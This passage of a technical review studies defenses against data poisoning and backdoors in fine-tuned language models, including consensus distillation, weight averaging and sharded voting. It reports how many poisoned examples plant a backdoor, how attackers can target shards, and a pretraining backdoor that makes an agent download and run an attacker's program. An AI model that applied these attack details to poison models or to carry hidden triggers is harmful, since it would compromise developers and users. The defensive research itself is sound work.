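Both minimum rules let a single source block a useful change. A dishonest vendor can do this by deliberately leaving a skill out of its data, and an honest vendor may not have covered that skill. Narang and colleagues tested this with four sources, three of which taught the model to end its responses with a joke. With the plain minimum, the model produced no jokes in 128 responses.

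Their remedy is a quorum, in which the system takes the $q$-th largest of the teachers' probabilities for each token and rescales the results. With four teachers and $q = 3$, a behaviour needs support from only three sources, and the system produced 104 jokes in 128 responses.

A quorum gives up some protection in return. With $m$ sources, an unwanted behaviour stays below the quorum only if at most $q-1$ sources teach it, whereas the minimum allows up to $m-1$. A wanted behaviour reaches the quorum if at most $m-q$ sources omit it. If the developer doesn't know whether dishonest sources will teach unwanted behaviours or omit wanted ones, the number of dishonest sources must stay within both limits, so they must be fewer than half, as with a vote.

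Semantic smoothing addresses the other problem, which arises when sources teach the same behaviour in different words. At each step, every teacher generates several short continuations. An encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, measures how similar the continuations are. If a continuation from teacher A closely resembles one from teacher B, the system adds some probability to the first token of A's continuation in B's distribution. It then applies one of the minimum rules.

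When one source's jokes began with "Joke:" and the other's with "Humor:", the plain minimum produced 5 jokes in 128 responses without smoothing and 111 with it. Matching was easier here than in ordinary text, because the program shortened any continuation that began with a label to just the label before comparing continuations.

Smoothing weakens the protection more fundamentally than a quorum does, because it lets a poisoned teacher change a clean teacher's probabilities. In the bleach example, the poisoned teacher might continue with "ammonia and wipe the surface" and the clean one with "water and wipe the surface", which an encoder could well rate as similar. Suppose each teacher writes four continuations, as in the experiment, and that three of the clean teacher's begin with "water" and one with "cold", while all of the poisoned teacher's begin with "ammonia". Suppose also that the tokens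 have an average probability of 0.8 and that all the continuations count as equally similar. With the experiment's settings, smoothing would then raise the final probability of "ammonia" from 20% to 49% under the plain minimum, and from 1% to 37% under the base-relative minimum.

### Three experiments

The simplest experiment used two sources with 1,000 examples each to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Both taught the model to end every response with a line starting "Joke:", but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Narang and colleagues trained the student on 2,000 responses written with the plain minimum. In 320 test responses, the student added the joke 94% of the time and never used either prefix. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. With eight sources, each with its own prefix, the plain minimum still produced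 the joke in 117 of 128 responses and never produced a prefix.

The second experiment replaced the prefixes with preferences that a reader of the data couldn't see. Qwen3-8B wrote number sequences under a hidden instruction to prefer either pandas or eagles, and a filter removed any output that named the animal. Each source combined one animal's sequences with examples of the joke. The student, trained with the base-relative minimum, added the joke in 86% of 6,400 responses. It named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers, compared with 92 for the starting model, and eagles in 352 of 1,800, compared with 357. Narang and colleagues count only increases, so the student's score is the 0.55-point rise for pandas, which could easily be due to chance. Consensus sampling rarely abstained here, but it kept more of the animal preferences than the base-relative minimum did.

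The third experiment combined a practical skill with a harmful one. Narang and colleagues trained six teachers, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 1,122 examples of classifying what a user wants from a voice assistant. They also trained the teachers on answers to 7,049 medical questions, using bad advice for three teachers and good advice for the other three. They then formed groups of four in which one, two or three teachers had learned the bad advice. They tested each system on 360 classification examples and 80 medical responses (five for each of 16 prompts), and another language model judged the advice.

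| System | Intents classified correctly | Bad advice in 80 responses: one bad source of four | Two bad sources | Three bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pooled data | 85–86% | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Averaged adapter weights | 87% | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Plain minimum | 87–88% | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Quorum of three | 86–88% | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Base-relative minimum | 87% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative minimum | 86–88% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
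| Consensus sampling, one source assumed safe | 78–80% | 0 (78 abstentions) | 0 (79 abstentions) | 0 (79 abstentions) |

The starting model classified 66% of the intents correctly and gave bad advice once in 80 responses. Teachers trained on the bad advice gave bad advice in about half of their responses.

The base-relative minimum worked well even with three bad sources because the one good source prevented a unanimous change, so the rule reverted to the starting model, which already gave good advice. It did somewhat worse than the plain minimum on a harder part of the task, extracting details such as times and places from the user's words. It scored about 72% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with about 75% for the plain minimum and 41% for the starting model.

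With two bad sources, 13 responses still contained bad advice, although requiring three teachers to agree should have prevented this. With two teachers on each side, the third-largest probability for any disputed word comes from a teacher that disfavours it. Good and bad words therefore both get low scores, and rescaling the scores can raise either.

How often consensus sampling abstains depends heavily on how many sources the developer assumes are safe. Most of the comparisons assumed one. Narang and colleagues also tried assuming three in the group with one bad source. Consensus sampling then answered 78 of the 80 medical requests, gave bad advice once, and classified 87% of the intents correctly. It did at least as well there as the base-relative minimum, although it still had to run all four teachers.

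The teachers within each medical group had the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training. Data from real vendors would differ in many more ways, so teachers trained on honest sources would probably agree less.

### Averaging the weights instead

Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned models also produces one model but takes much less computation, since it requires no new responses and no student. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) found that averaging preserves what the models share and tends to remove what only one of them learned. Averaging removed misleading shortcuts more effectively than training on the combined data, but a shortcut that the models shared survived. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) applied the idea to backdoors by averaging a compromised model with others that might contain different backdoors. *BadJudge* (2025) merged two poisoned models that grade other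 models' answers, giving each equal weight.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much bad behaviour survives merging. They used models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, so that they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too. They merged the models' LoRA adapters (the small matrices added in fine-tuning) in different proportions. The table shows the share of the broad misalignment that remained.

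| Starting model | Merged with | 10% weight on the second adapter | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Another misaligned adapter | 89% | 84% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | A harmless adapter | 78% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Another misaligned adapter | 92% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A harmless adapter | 77% | 30% | 1% |

Mixing in a harmless adapter at equal weight removed nearly all of the broad misalignment. The narrow behaviour was harder to remove. When the harmless adapter had 40% of the weight, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tests a merged model only with general questions could therefore miss the remaining harm.

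The results for merging with another misaligned adapter also matter for the consensus methods, because sources that seem independent can share a flaw. The medical and financial datasets covered different subjects but produced the same side effect. If the only two sources share a flaw, the plain and base-relative minimums both preserve it. With more sources, one clean source can still block the flaw under either rule, but a quorum lets it through once $q$ sources share it. In the medical experiment, a quorum of three with three bad sources gave bad advice in 45% of responses, almost as often as the bad teachers.

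An attacker could also create agreement on purpose, because the sources supply the prompts for the new responses. For example, a dishonest source could include prompts that openly ask for the unwanted behaviour, and all the teachers might comply. Narang and colleagues have not tested attackers who adapt to the rule.

Averaging offers less protection when an attacker can take part repeatedly. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 16 organizations that train on private data and average their adapters with their neighbours' after every round. One attacker trained its model to refuse any request containing a trigger. The backdoor had little effect on the others for the first twelve rounds and then spread quickly. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the attacker's neighbours ended up refusing 48–63%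 of triggered requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example.

Biswas and colleagues reduced this to at most 2.2% by having the recipients of each adapter test it before averaging. The recipients show the adapter an example of a refusal, measure how readily it copies the refusal, and reject the adapter if most of them find that it copies too often. A second test checks for a memorized refusal. Together the tests caught every backdoored adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of the clean ones. Both tests target refusals, so other backdoors might need different tests.

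### How closely the student follows its teachers

In most of the experiments by Narang and colleagues, the student behaved much like the combined teachers.

| Experiment | Wanted behaviour, teachers combined | Wanted behaviour, student | Unwanted behaviour, teachers combined | Unwanted behaviour, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes, two sources | 305 of 320 | 301 of 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Quorum, four sources | 104 of 128 | 115 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
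| Smoothing, two sources | 111 of 128 | 110 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal preferences, two sources | 88.3% | 86.2% | 1.56 points | 0.55 points |
| Intents and medical advice, three bad sources of four | 313 of 360 | 312 of 360 | 3 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Jokes and medical advice, five bad shards of six | 251 of 320 | 203 of 320 | 5 of 320 | 12 of 320 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment and is the closest to a voting defense, because the five bad teachers trained on disjoint shards of one dataset. The student added the joke much less often than the combined teachers did. It gave bad advice more often, but that difference could be due to chance. Narang and colleagues caution that the two evaluations did not use exactly the same software and judge, so distillation may not explain the whole gap.

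In the same experiment, the model trained on pooled data gave bad advice in 28 of 320 responses, and the model with averaged weights did so in 43, so the student still did better than both. Consensus sampling produced bad advice in two responses but abstained on 231 requests.

### Why the student has no certificate

A limit on how much poisoning can change the combined teachers' responses doesn't carry over to a student model trained on those responses. Suppose a rule guarantees that poisoning makes any response at most 1% more likely than it would be with clean data. That is a strong guarantee for one response, but the student learns from thousands. For 4,096 independently drawn responses, the guarantee allows poisoning to make a given set up to $1.01^{4096}$, or about $5 \times 10^{17}$, times as likely. It therefore puts no useful limit on the chance of drawing a training set that produces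 a harmful student.

Small shifts spread over many examples can change a student. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's traits from text that has no visible connection to them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this happening when the student and teacher share a starting model, even after a filter has removed every trace of the trait's meaning. In consensus distillation, the student and its teachers always share a starting model.

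In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) explain subliminal learning as an accumulation of small changes. The teacher's bias makes some of its outputs slightly more likely, and each training step on those outputs moves the student a little in the same direction. By limiting movement in that direction during training, they reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Rewriting the text may not be enough to remove hidden traits, which can survive even faithful paraphrasing, according to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026).

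A stability certificate could carry over to the student under strict conditions. If the prompts come from a trusted source, the student's training is deterministic, and poisoning $k$ examples can't change any of the new responses, then it can't change the student either. But the student's certificate is only as large as the smallest one among its training responses, and with thousands of long responses, at least one close vote is almost certain. Leaving out responses with close votes wouldn't solve this, because poisoning could also change which ones are left out.

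PATE, a framework from privacy research, provides a guarantee that extends to the student. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) describes how teachers trained on disjoint parts of the private data label public examples by a privacy-protecting vote, and the student learns only from those labels. Each label adds a known privacy loss. If the total loss gives a strict differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon$, then adding or removing one private example changes the probability that the trained student falls in any given set by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ poisoned examples, the factor is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 55 for four examples when $\varepsilon$ is 1. Each additional label raises $\varepsilon$, and generated text would need a label for every token.

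## Testing the defense against actual attacks

Certificates are based on the assumption that a single poisoned example is enough to control a shard's model, so a vote may withstand far more poison than its certificate covers. The difference depends on how many examples it takes to plant a backdoor in one shard model, and on whether the backdoored models then produce the same output.

### How many examples a backdoor needs

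Souly and colleagues got their figure of 250 documents by training 72 models from scratch. They used eight combinations of model size and amount of clean text, added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. To measure the gibberish backdoor, they compared the perplexity of the output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

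Planting a backdoor during fine-tuning took fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when the prompt contained a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights) by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90.

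These backdoors are simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the full training of a realistic assistant. Later clean training can weaken them. When the researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, about 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

### From one model to 20 shards

Suppose it takes 250 poisoned documents to backdoor each of 20 shard models, the same number as for a single model. An attacker who can choose the shard for each document needs 11 × 250, or 2,750, documents to backdoor a majority of the models. If the documents are spread evenly across the shards, the attacker needs about 20 × 250, or 5,000. A certificate for 20 shards covers at most nine poisoned documents.

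This is an extrapolation, though it has some direct support. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, a twentieth of which is 13 billion. Their smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, and 250 documents planted the backdoor there too. The exact threshold is unclear, because 100 documents failed and they tested nothing between 100 and 250. If slightly more than 100 were enough, the aimed attack would take about 1,100 documents and the scattered one about 2,000.

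Splitting the data would therefore mean that an attacker needs 11 to 20 times as many poisoned documents as for an attack on a single model. That may not stop a determined attacker on the open web, since 5,000 such documents would make up only about 0.003% of the 260 billion tokens.

For fine-tuning, if an attacker needs 50 to 90 poisoned examples per shard, an aimed attack would need 550 to 990 in total and a scattered one 1,000 to 1,800. The scattered attack would have to poison 2% to 3.6% of a 50,000-example dataset. This reasoning is less reliable for very small shards. Souly and colleagues tested no fine-tuning dataset with fewer than 1,000 examples, and a developer may train on a small shard for many passes, repeating each poisoned example.

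The number of shards an attacker needs to poison also depends on the backdoor's output. Models with the gibberish backdoor output tokens almost at random from a huge vocabulary, so 15 of them would probably vote for 15 different tokens, and the five clean models would win if even two or three of them agreed. A backdoor that always outputs the same sentence is much more dangerous because all the poisoned models vote for the same token at every step. If the clean models disagree, this backdoor can win with fewer than 11 poisoned shards.

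### A backdoor attack on a 20-shard vote

Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack of this second, more coordinated kind. They poisoned about 10% of a preference dataset by changing the preferred responses to mention a target: immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They compared one model trained on the whole dataset with a token-by-token vote among 20 shard models.

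Attack success here means how much more often the target appears in responses to triggered prompts than with clean training data. The table gives results at temperature 0.8, with the single model's rate first and the vote's second.

| Model | Immigration | Trump | Starbucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15.7% → 0.00% | 47.0% → 1.86% | 37.1% → 2.97% | 48.9% → 5.73% |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.34% → 0.44% | 5.87% → 1.56% | 8.40% → 0.89% | 13.3% → 1.11% |
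| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5% → 2.90% | 32.3% → 1.48% | 11.9% → 0.22% | 31.1% → 1.93% |

The vote had a lower rate in every case, including at a temperature of 0.25. It also reduced a side effect of the attack. On prompts without the trigger, the rate at which the single OLMo model mentioned Tesla differed from that of a clean model by 26 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the vote.

No certificate applied to this test because a certificate covers at most nine poisoned shards, and poisoning 10% of the data at random almost certainly put poisoned examples in all 20. The attack's success rates were low because it failed to control enough votes, an outcome the proof does not guarantee.

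### Why the success rate fell

The vote may not account for the whole improvement, because the models also differed in how long they trained. Ghitu and Wicker gave both systems the same total amount of training, so the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250.

For OLMo, each step used 80 examples, so the single model processed 400,000 examples, counting repeats, of which about 40,000 were poisoned. Each shard model processed 20,000, of which about 2,000 were poisoned. The shard models may have had too little training to learn the backdoor well.

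A short training run can be enough to implant some backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, in about 31 steps. The model then complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger. But it was trained on examples of the responses it should give, whereas Ghitu and Wicker trained their models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their attack seems harder to learn, since it succeeded less than half the time even after 5,000 steps.

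A rough calculation also suggests that the shard models had weaker backdoors than the single model. Suppose a mention of Tesla depended on one word, and each shard model independently chose that word 48.9% of the time, like the single OLMo model. At least 11 of the 20 would then choose it in about 37% of responses, far more than the 5.73% that Ghitu and Wicker measured. A rate of about 35% per shard model would produce the measured result. The calculation is not conclusive, because the shard models can mention Tesla at different points in a response, which would split their votes and could suppress even a strong backdoor.

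Temperature may explain another part of the drop. A vote tends to choose the most popular token, much as a single model does at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.25 reduced the attack's success against the single model in all 12 cases, including from 48.9% to 34.2% for OLMo and Tesla. At the lower temperature, the attack's success against the vote was only 2.75%, so temperature can't explain most of the difference.

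Ghitu and Wicker report no result for a shard model on its own, or for a single model trained for only 250 steps. If one shard model mentioned Tesla about 6% more often than a clean one, voting would have added almost nothing, and a developer could get the same protection by running one model instead of 20. Voting would be responsible for the protection if the shard model's rate was near 49%.

The comparison is fair for a developer who only wants to know whether the complete system resisted this attack, because shard models normally train for fewer steps. But with shorter training, the models may also learn less of what the developer wants. The test measured only how often the targets appeared, not how much useful behaviour the shard models learned from the preference data.

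### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where larger shards are less safe against actual attacks, despite diluting the poison with more clean data.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was instructed to answer only in German and then asked to continue number sequences for a user named Michael. It output only lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when the prompt contained the name Michael.

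They next added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or unnamed users. After training on this mixture, the model answered 72% of the prompts containing "Michael" in German, and none of the other prompts. The extra training steps don't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model identify the trigger. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so either could be the trigger for German. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the influence of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

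The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. The researchers used 600 examples in which the model answered Michael with archaic bird names. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its responses to prompts with that name. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%.

Clean data strengthens a backdoor only if it resembles the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared. A fine-tuning dataset for a single task, such as choosing software tools, would naturally contain many clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones.

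To see what this implies for shard size, consider the simple regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose. The share of the hidden behaviour that the trained model picks up is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training holds the model back from associating the behaviour with the task and with the trigger.

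The paper uses the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With these values and perfectly matching clean data, $L$ is 0.76 for the full dataset of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. If a hash function splits the dataset into 20 shards, each receives about 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, and $L$ falls to 0.14. The proportion of poison is the same, but a model trained on one shard has fewer examples from which to learn the backdoor.

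The experiments suggest that splitting could have an even stronger effect. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned examples and didn't learn it from 400. A shard with 250 poisoned examples would be well below this minimum. Clarke and colleagues also observed directly that the same fraction of poison could succeed in a large training set and fail in a small one.

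Like the certificates, this favours many small shards, which worsens the conflict with accuracy. Models trained on larger shards learn more about the task, but those shards also contain more poisoned examples and more of the clean examples that make the trigger stand out. An attacker who can target particular shards may get around the protection that small shards provide. With 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples in the same shard, the formula gives $L = 0.63$.

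The effect also complicates splitting by source. If one vendor's data consists entirely of poisoned number lists, the model trained on that shard might learn no backdoor, while a model trained on everyone's data would. A developer who tested that vendor's data alone would wrongly conclude it was harmless. A dishonest vendor could still plant the backdoor in its shard's model by including matching clean examples in its delivery.

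These results come mostly from small models, LoRA fine-tuning and data that the researchers designed for the purpose. Clean data also isn't always necessary for a model to learn a backdoor. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. Extra clean data can eventually weaken a backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor faded when there was so much clean data that training batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

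### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor in a shared starting model can reach every shard model, but only if it survives fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning in an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The backdoor made a model acting as an agent run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. After pretraining, the models went through three more stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples of good responses, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

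One trigger was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from a user at Anthropic. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

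| Model size | Success with a path as trigger | Success with unusual characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates were measured after all three training stages. For the largest model, clean preference training and reinforcement learning had hardly any effect on the path trigger, whose success rate was already 92.0% after the first stage. The backdoored models also performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never wrote the command without the trigger.

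The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the command. In the successful attack, the documents described the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, for example in what looked like a technical note. When the documents showed conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model with the path trigger succeeded only 3.2% of the time.

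Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using the unusual characters as the trigger. At 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at 0.1% for the same random seed. The small figures are uncertain, because they trained only one model at each of the lower rates and the higher rate of 0.01% gave just 0.8%. Still, this attack clearly needed far more documents to work often than the 250 that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish, so their count shouldn't be used as a general threshold for backdoors.

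If a developer fine-tuned 20 shard models from this 4-billion-parameter model, all 20 would probably inherit the backdoor, but a vote might still make the attack rarer. An attack on a single agent needs to succeed in only one of 32 attempts, while an attack on a vote needs many models to choose the command at the same time. The vote would rarely pass the command on if each model wrote it in only 10% of attempts, but usually would if each wrote it in 80%.

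Splitting the pretraining data would avoid the shared starting model, but 20 shards of this dataset would contain only 5 billion tokens each. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 250 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest model Hu and colleagues trained. The trend in the table suggests that such a model might be harder to backdoor, but it would be a much less capable agent.

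### A test procedure

A useful test starts by adding increasing numbers of poisoned examples to one shard, for instance 10, 30, 100 and 300, to find the smallest number $d$ that reliably produces the backdoor in that shard's model. The shard should keep its normal clean data, since Clarke and colleagues showed that poisoned examples that are harmless alone can work when mixed with other data.

With 20 shards, the developer then runs two attacks on the whole system. In the first, the attacker knows the splitting rule and puts $d$ poisoned examples into each of 11 shards. In the second, the attacker spreads about $20d$ poisoned examples over all 20 shards. Repeating both attacks with half and double the amount of poison shows whether the defense weakens gradually or fails suddenly. The developer should also try the first attack on fewer than 11 shards.

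Several comparisons separate the effect of voting from other causes:

| System to compare with the vote | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Each shard model alone | The effect of voting |
| One model trained on all the data for as many steps as a shard model | The effect of shorter training |
| One model trained on all the data for the normal number of steps | The protection gained and the accuracy lost by the whole defense |
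| The same vote trained on clean data | How often the target appears without an attack |
| The starting model | What fine-tuning added, and whether the backdoor was already there |

All of these systems should choose tokens in the same way. The simplest choice is to take the most probable token every time, so that a difference in randomness isn't mistaken for a benefit of voting.

The developer should test each system on prompts with the trigger, the same prompts without it, and prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger. Souly and colleagues used similar but incorrect triggers to check how precise a backdoor was. The developer should also record the lead at every vote as well as the final text. A small lead on triggered prompts would show that the attack had nearly succeeded, even if no harmful response appeared.

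The attacks should include targets with fixed wording and targets with varied wording. If every poisoned example says "mix bleach with ammonia", the poisoned models can all vote for the same words. If the examples give the same advice in different words, the votes may split, but a search for one phrase will miss the attacks that do succeed. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether a response gives the dangerous advice in any wording.

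Detecting rare successes takes many prompts. If an attack fails on all of 100 independent prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 1,000 prompts with no successes, the limit is about 0.3%. Whether a backdoor forms can also depend on chance in training, so the developer should repeat the most important tests on models trained with new random seeds.

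Finally, the developer has to check how well the system learned the intended task, because a system can resist poisoned fine-tuning data by learning almost nothing from any of its data. This means comparing the vote's accuracy on that task with the accuracy of the starting model and of a single model trained on all the data, using the same models as in the attack tests.
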